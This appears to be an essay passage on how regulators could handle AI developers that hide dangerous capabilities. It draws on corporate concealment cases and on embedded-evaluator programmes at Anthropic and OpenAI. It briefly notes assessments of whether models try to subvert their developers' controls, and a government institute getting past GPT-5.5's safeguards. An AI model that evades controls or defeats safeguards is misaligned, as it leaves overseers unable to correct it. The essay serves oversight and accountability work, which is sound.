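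The investigation probably gave Uber's staff more reason to hide the second breach. The hackers had got in by a route much like the one used in 2014, so reporting it would have shown that Uber had not fixed a problem it had been discussing with the regulator for over a year. An open case can thus discourage a company from disclosing new problems. A developer that finds another escaped agent while negotiating over the first would feel the same pressure, and OpenAI may feel it too as it answers California's lawsuit.

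Uber disclosed the breach in November 2017, after a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, ordered an inquiry. He had less reason than his predecessors to defend the decision to conceal it. The delay hurt others, because the two hackers broke into another technology company after Uber paid them.

The FTC had not yet finalised its consent order with Uber, so it revised the terms. The version approved in October 2018 required Uber to send the FTC every outside audit of its privacy programme, not just the first. Uber could also face civil penalties if it failed to report certain later incidents. The FTC still imposed no fine. The states and the District of Columbia had obtained $148 million from Uber the month before.

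The revised order corrected what the FTC had missed, but only because the new management disclosed the breach. The company had paid the hackers to keep quiet, and the FTC had no way to detect a breach itself. If Khosrowshahi had also said nothing, the FTC would presumably have finalised the weaker order and spent years supervising a company that had deceived it during the talks.

In July 2022, federal prosecutors gave Uber a non-prosecution agreement over its 2016 data breach. Uber admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach, and it agreed to help prosecute Joe Sullivan, its former security chief. A jury convicted him that October of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of hiding a crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

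### How often do companies reoffend?

The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson also broke a deferred prosecution agreement, as Boeing did. It signed the agreement in 2019 over foreign bribery, but prosecutors found that it had not truthfully disclosed all it knew about the original misconduct. Like Uber, it had withheld facts from the people it had promised to help. Ericsson pleaded guilty in 2023 and paid another $207 million.

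In *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019), the consumer group Public Citizen counted dozens of repeat offenders among companies that had received agreements letting them avoid prosecution, and argued that leniency had failed to deter them. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before.

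Her figure is the share of settlements that involve a repeat offender, which can differ a lot from the share of companies that reoffend. Suppose 200 companies settle, and 25 of them settle a second time. Then 11% of the 225 settlements involve a repeat offender, and one company in eight has reoffended. If instead five of the 200 settle six times each and the rest settle once, repeats are still 11% of 225 settlements, but only one company in 40 has reoffended.

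Even a correct reoffending rate wouldn't show whether the agreements work. Prosecutors choose which companies to treat leniently, and they may choose those they think most likely to reform. A bank with 200,000 employees has far more opportunities to break the law than a firm with 50, and is also more likely to settle than to plead guilty. A company under supervision may simply get caught more often. Garrett's data show which companies returned to court, but not which ones reoffended undetected. To measure the effect of leniency, researchers would need to compare similar companies that committed similar offences but were treated differently, and there are few such pairs.

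The best evidence concerns the size of the penalty rather than its form. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021), Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin found that repeat offending among public companies had increased. The repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders, yet their fines were smaller in proportion to revenue and market value. Size could explain both facts, since large companies offend more often, for the reason just given, and have better lawyers. But a fine that a company barely notices is unlikely to change what it does, and by that measure Boeing's $243.6 million and SB 53's $1 million are both small.

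*What Works?* (2016), a review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, found that authorities deterred such crime most consistently when they combined several measures, such as inspections, penalties and help with compliance. The evidence for any single measure was weaker. This matches the Volkswagen case, in which the regulators relied on tests, a refusal to approve new cars and finally a prosecution.

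### Punishing the company or the person

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders. The people who hid the hazard may have left by the time anyone imposes the fine. Boeing's first chief technical pilot moved to an airline in July 2018, three months before the Lion Air crash.

He also had personal reasons to keep quiet. In 2014 he wrote that "if we lose Level B", meaning the cheaper training, he would be blamed for costing Boeing tens of millions of dollars. For someone in his position, telling the FAA about MCAS carried an immediate risk to his career, while a fine on Boeing was remote and he wouldn't have to pay it. An engineer at an AI developer whose test results could delay a launch might reason the same way, and SB 53's penalties apply to the developer, not to the engineer or the manager who tells them to say nothing.

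Managers can face prison, but prosecutors seldom charge them. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Garrett examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases. If the overseer has a 0.4 chance of discovering a concealment, as in the running example, the chance that anyone is charged is about 14%, and the chance for any particular manager is lower.

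The three cases had very different results for individuals:

| Company | Individuals prosecuted in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Several engineers and executives | One manager got seven years in prison and an engineer got 40 months; most of the others stayed in Germany, out of reach |
| Boeing | The former chief technical pilot | Acquitted in 2022 |
| Uber | The security chief | Convicted; three years' probation |

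Boeing's pilot, Mark Forkner, argued that he was a scapegoat for the whole company's failures. The jury acquitted him, although Boeing had already admitted that he deceived the FAA. O'Connor saw no contradiction, because the case against Boeing concerned the company's culture. Nobody has gone to prison for the concealment, and no senior manager has stood trial for it. Garrett found that this was common, and that most of the people prosecutors charged were not the most senior.

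Companies have an interest in individual employees taking the blame. Uber avoided prosecution partly by helping to convict Sullivan, and Boeing's 2021 agreement attributed the deception to two pilots. Giving up an employee may be easier for a company than examining why that employee thought it safer to lie. But prosecutors often can't prove who knew what without the company's help. In Sullivan's case, they also gave immunity to an Uber lawyer who had worked on the cover-up, in exchange for his testimony.

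Individual penalties could make concealment harder to organise, because each person asked to take part would risk punishment. They could also discourage those who did take part from confessing. After Sullivan's conviction, a security chief who discovers that a colleague hid a breach last year has a strong reason to report it at once, but one who helped hide it knows that reporting it may lead to a trial. No study has established which effect is larger. Volkswagen's employee came forward in August 2015, before any of his colleagues had been charged, when the company was about to lose approval to sell its new models and regulators already had most of the evidence.

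## What terms would keep talks from becoming a reward?

Volkswagen's employee told the truth once staying silent had become worse than confessing. An overseer can try to put an AI developer in the same position by setting terms for talks. Most of these terms would have prevented a failure in the nuclear, biological or corporate cases, and all of them have drawbacks.

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that if a model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, the company will secure the model's weights and let only a few employees use it. In March an unreleased model crosses this biological-weapons threshold. Executives keep it in general use inside the company because it speeds up research, and in April the company sends California a summary saying its tests found nothing of concern. In September a member of the testing team takes the results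 to the state's Attorney General. SB 53 protects her from retaliation because her job is to assess catastrophic risk.

If the whistleblower is right, the company has concealed a dangerous capability in the full sense. But the overseer has only her account and a few files, and a colleague may have repeated the test and got a different result without her knowing. The terms therefore have to be tolerable for a company that turns out to be innocent.

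### The first hours

The overseer should preserve the evidence before anyone senior at the company hears of the complaint. Otherwise, the developer could edit or destroy the records, and nobody could later establish what the model could do. The Attorney General could serve a subpoena along with a demand that the company stop deleting messages and test logs. He could also ask for a digital fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The state would keep the fingerprints, and the dangerous material would stay where it was.

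A fingerprint can't reveal a file that the company left out, so investigators would have to compare the company's list with the employee's. The demand also alerts the company, and if only five people saw the results, managers will soon guess who talked. Asking for every dangerous-capability test from the past year would protect the employee better, but it would give the investigators much more to read.

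Deleting the model may be the safest way to handle it, but that would destroy evidence. To avoid Iraq's mistake of destroying weapons without witnesses, the company could move one copy to a machine with no network connection and delete the others while outsiders watch.

The other urgent term is an interim halt, during which nobody may use the model except to test it. This stops the developer from profiting while the talks continue. In the running example, the hidden capability earns $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day, and a halt would cost an innocent developer the same amount. If misuse of the model would do $10 billion of harm, a day's halt is worth its cost when it removes a chance of that misuse greater than about 1 in 1,800. If the overseer thinks the employee has only an even chance of being right, the daily risk, assuming she is right, would have to be above about 1 in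 900.

A few hundred vetted employees may well pose a smaller risk than that. But a pandemic could do $1 trillion of harm, which would lower the first threshold to about 1 in 180,000 a day. The overseer doesn't know any of these numbers on the first afternoon. It could reasonably start with a full ten-day halt and narrow the restrictions as it learns more.

A sudden halt can also cause accidents, because developers use internal models to maintain infrastructure and check other models. The company should be able to request exceptions in writing, each with an end date and a named person responsible for it.

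### The first month

Once the evidence is safe, the overseer should demand a complete declaration from the developer by a fixed date, say 30 days later. It would list every dangerous-capability test the developer had run on the model, everyone who saw the results, every copy of the weights, and every statement to an overseer that relied on the tests. The deadline prevents the developer from admitting each fact only after investigators have found it.

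The main drawback of demanding a complete declaration is the cheater's dilemma, in which an honest declaration may reveal other violations and make the company look worse. Suppose declaring a second secret would cost the developer $500 million, and outsiders have a 0.5 chance of finding it. The developer will leave it out unless the penalty for omitting it exceeds $1 billion. If the chance of discovery is only 0.1, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion. Demanding completeness therefore achieves little without serious inspection.

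Large companies also make honest mistakes. The overseer could allow two weeks for corrections without penalty and treat any omission after that as a new concealment. A dishonest developer might use that time to find out what the inspectors already know, so the inspectors should keep their findings private until it ends.

Outsiders then need to check the declaration against the logs and run the model themselves. They can probably be more confident about what the company knew than about how dangerous the model is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). That limits what an overseer can learn about the danger, but a file can still show that executives read an alarming result in March,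 even if the result was wrong.

### Could embedded evaluators do the checking?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside the company with access much like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November Anthropic had a team in place on roughly those terms, while OpenAI had agreed to narrower ones.

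Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture was an awkward choice because the two companies already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

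Publication was the harder issue. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The developers feared that evaluators would take secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would protect secrets but might discourage staff from speaking freely.

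On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have Anthropic's hardware, office space and internal tools, and can publish without prior approval (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

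Evaluators with that access would have a good chance of finding the hidden results in the invented case, but METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio specialises in biological risk, so it is the evaluator best able to recognise an alarming biology result. It is in the lowest tier, where evaluators conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

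Redactions can also weaken a report. An earlier, separate METR review, published in November, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details could help other companies go faster. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, but not from a regulator investigating a concealment.

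OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had agreed terms with METR and three research organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks | One run in the first phase |
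| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The details come from OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from two assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. None of the four assessors is reviewing biological-weapons tests. As thezvi also points out, none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as the invented developer failed to do. Transluce can't tell the public about its results for internal-only models.

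The rules on talking to staff would also get in the way. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The testing-team member in the example would be better off going straight to the Attorney General.

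Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Such messages would be the best evidence of what the executives in the example knew. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine and how redactions affected its conclusions.

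After the Hugging Face breach, outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyze it. One investigator said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). Investigators of a deliberate concealment would need longer, because someone might have arranged the records to mislead them.

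These programmes give an overseer a trained team and a working arrangement for access, but they are voluntary and the developer chooses the evaluators. If the overseer suspects a developer of lying, it should choose the evaluators itself, receive the unredacted report, and insist that the evaluators may speak to any employee in private. Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. Few organisations could meet these conditions and still have the expertise, so the overseer may have to wait for a team or accept one that has worked for a developer before.

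### Keeping the penalty apart

The developer will want to know what penalty it faces while the evaluators work, but the officials who discuss facts and remedies should have no authority to tell it what the penalty will be. Otherwise the developer could offer better security for the weights in return for a smaller fine, even though it had already promised that security and the fine would be for breaking the promise.

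The employee has already come forward, so the developer has little claim to leniency for reporting itself. The overseer could still publish a fixed credit for cooperation. In the running example, a 10% credit reduces the $8 billion penalty to $7.2 billion and the expected penalty to $2.88 billion, still more than the $2 billion gain. Because the credit is the same for everyone, the developer can't raise it by withholding something useful.

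This separation needs two teams, which is hard for a state with one AI Science Advisor. It may also make the company's lawyers refuse to answer anything. A rule on how the government can use statements made in the talks should reduce that risk, but its details matter. The developer would say little if prosecutors could use every statement. But if they could use neither the statements nor anything they learned from them, the developer could make every incriminating document unusable by mentioning it on the first day.

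A middle rule would stop the government from using what people say in the talks to prove the original concealment. The government could still use documents that already existed, no matter who mentioned them in the talks, and a deliberate lie would lose all protection. Current American law protects less, because the usual federal protection for settlement talks has an exception for criminal cases when the talks were with a regulator or other enforcement body. A written agreement could fill that gap, but it would bind only the government that signs it.

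### The following year

Suppose the evaluators confirm the employee's account. The company agrees to secure the weights, retest the model and submit to checks for a year, and it wants to use the model again. The overseer can lift the restrictions in stages, each after outsiders confirm that the company has completed a particular step.

Suppose the programme costs the developer $600 million in four equal steps, and renewed use of the model is worth $1 billion to it. If the overseer lifts every restriction after the first step, the developer saves $450 million by stopping there. If the overseer lifts none until the end, the developer has to spend all $600 million trusting that the overseer will keep its word. If the overseer instead lifts restrictions worth $250 million after each $150 million step, both sides have a reason to continue. This requires a great deal of checking, and an overseer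 that is slow to grant relief it owes will lose the developer's cooperation.

The evaluators also have to test the version that people will use. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An overseer that lifted restrictions at that point would have been relying on OpenAI's word. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Any relief granted because of a finding should end when that finding lapses.

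The agreement also needs a snapback clause that restores the restrictions and any suspended penalty if the developer breaches it. The developer should agree in advance to extend the time limits, to avoid a dispute like the one in the Boeing case. The prosecutors in that case also had no independent way to detect a breach, so the triggers should be things that outsiders can observe, such as a missed deadline, a missing log or a locked door. The restrictions could return after 14 days unless a judge suspended them, so that the developer couldn't delay them by arguing.

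An automatic penalty can punish an innocent company for a technical fault, so a small breach should restore only a small part of the penalty. Restoring a penalty also may not bring inspectors back, as the renewed sanctions on Iran showed, so the overseer should have copies of the important records stored outside the developer's control before it grants the first relief.

Someone at the company also has to be accountable for the declaration. A named executive could sign it under penalty of perjury after asking each team leader to confirm their part in writing. American securities law has required something similar of chief executives and finance chiefs since 2002. This would make it harder for senior managers to claim later that a junior employee misled them, since they would have had to ask the team leaders directly. But executives who face prison for a false declaration will let lawyers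 edit every sentence, and they may still blame a subordinate.

A vaguer duty would be easier to agree to but harder to enforce. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured. It thinks the most important one is the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. An outsider would find it far harder to check what a director considered than to check whether an executive's signed list of tests is complete.

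Finally, the overseer should publish the agreement, the penalty and the evaluators' main findings by a date fixed at the start. Other developers would see how the concealment was punished, victims could object before the deal became final, and officials would find it harder to drop the matter. The overseer would have to leave out anything that could help people make a pathogen. Publication would also give other plaintiffs material for their lawsuits, which would make the developer less willing to settle.

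### What the EU and California could require now

The European Commission comes closest to having a ready-made procedure. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand documents and information from a provider, in a request that states its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Before the Commission makes the demand, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may start a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the office suspects concealment, it should probably skip that step to avoid alerting the company.

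*Article 93* then lets the European Commission tell a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold another structured dialogue first. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares Article 93 of the AI Act with EU competition law, under which companies can offer to change their behaviour to end a case, normally without a finding of guilt or a fine. The Commission can reopen a competition case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a commitment to offer Windows users a choice of browser. Article 93 has no clause on reopening a case, so the Commission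 would be wise to write one into each decision.

How commitments affect fines is less clear. Commitments under Article 93 concern future risk, so the Commission could accept the developer's security plan and still fine it under Article 101 for lying. But the Commission must take commitments into account when it sets a fine, so a developer can hope that a generous plan will reduce it. The company's lawyers would also argue that "no further grounds for action" covered the lie. The Commission could prevent that argument by stating that its decision settles only the question of risk, and by setting the fine for the lie separately.

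The invented case also exposes a gap in the Commission's powers. The Commission can restrict a model's availability on the market, but this model was never for sale. The Act's preamble suggests that the rules may not apply at all to a model used purely for internal processes, unless it is essential to a product or affects people's rights. The developer could reasonably argue that the Commission had no authority to ask.

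| Term | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Can request documents | Subpoena, or a court order |
| Interim halt | Can restrict a model on the market; internal use is doubtful | Only if a judge grants an injunction |
| Complete declaration | Request with a deadline, backed by fines | Subpoena, and SB 53's ban on false statements |
| Outside verification | Can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts | By agreement or court order |
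| Separate penalty | The same institution handles both | One office receives reports and the Attorney General sues |
| Staged relief and snapback | Would have to write them into binding commitments | Would have to write them into a settlement that a judge can enforce |
| Named executives | Fines fall on the provider | SB 53 fines fall on the developer; perjury law covers sworn statements |

In California, most of the terms require a court order or the developer's consent. SB 53's fines are too small to persuade a company to accept these terms, but the prospect of an injunction or a claim on its profits might. If the court grants either in the suit against OpenAI, later developers will have more reason to agree to strict terms without a trial.

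### When the overseer can't compel the developer

If the same employee worked for a developer in another country, the Commission could still fine the company or ban its models from the European market, as long as it sold to Europeans. A ban would achieve little if the company had no European customers or had already published the model's weights for anyone to download.

Advanced chips offer another kind of leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of these chips only if the companies accept oversight. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without certified rules couldn't import the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, so exporting countries could enforce the import ban more easily than controls on nuclear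 equipment. But a ban would leave the developer with the chips it already has. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training across many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres.

A developer with its government's backing is even harder to negotiate with, because the talks are then between states. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the subject, Axios reported. Officials could use the channel to ask about the employee's claim and to warn each other of a theft. But a channel for messages doesn't give either government a right to enter the other's laboratories, and a government that sponsored the concealment can deny it, as Soviet officials denied having biological weapons.

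Inspections could test the denial, but they can reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side being inspected. If the inspector needs to see more than the other state can safely show, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer one. Their cases include Iraq after the Gulf War, where inspectors searching for hidden weapons could also learn how Saddam protected himself.

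This problem is acute for AI. To confirm that a model can't help make a pathogen, inspectors may need to run it without its safeguards and examine its training. They would learn much about how to build a rival model, and perhaps about military uses. Inspectors could answer some questions with less access. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips, which would show an auditor whether a chip was busy without revealing what it was computing. That could help detect a secret training run, but it wouldn't reveal that a company had hidden a test result. A treaty between rivals may therefore have to limit the size of training runs and leave particular capabilities to each country's own regulators.

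A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, takes this approach. The draft limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model. A government that suspects a violation asks for an explanation and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, can seek a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the government has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may take "protective actions" as a last resort, normally after milder measures such as sanctions.

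The early steps would make it hard for a violator to stall. The last step gives the treaty a force that no domestic AI law has, but it could also lead a government to hide its programme more carefully, or to refuse inspections that might help an attacker choose targets. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the draft treaty.

### When to refuse talks

An overseer should refuse to negotiate while the danger is immediate. If the model's weights are being copied to an unknown server, or an employee has used it to order materials for a pathogen, the overseer should warn the people at risk, seek an emergency order and call the police. It still needs to speak to the developer, which may be the only one that knows where the copies are, but it should ask for facts and action within hours and offer nothing in return. If the developer withholds a location to bargain over its fine, the overseer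 should add that to the case against it.

Refusing to negotiate also makes sense when the violator wants delay. An overseer can test for this by asking on the first day for something an honest company could hand over within 48 hours, such as the March test log. If the company instead offers a meeting, a working group or a new policy, that is a fairly good sign that it wants delay. One missed deadline may only mean that its lawyers are cautious, so the overseer could allow a short extension, then end the talks and go to court if the company misses that too.

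The overseer can also make delay unprofitable. The developer in the running example gains about $167 million for each month that it keeps using the model. The overseer could agree to talk only if the developer deposits that sum in an account each month, to be returned with interest if the evaluators clear the model. A developer that wanted to resolve the matter would lose little by agreeing. The sum would be hard to estimate for an internal model, and the developer could refuse because neither SB 53 nor the EU Act provides for such a deposit. Even then, the overseer would lose nothing by asking, provided it had already secured the records and hadn't postponed its lawsuit.
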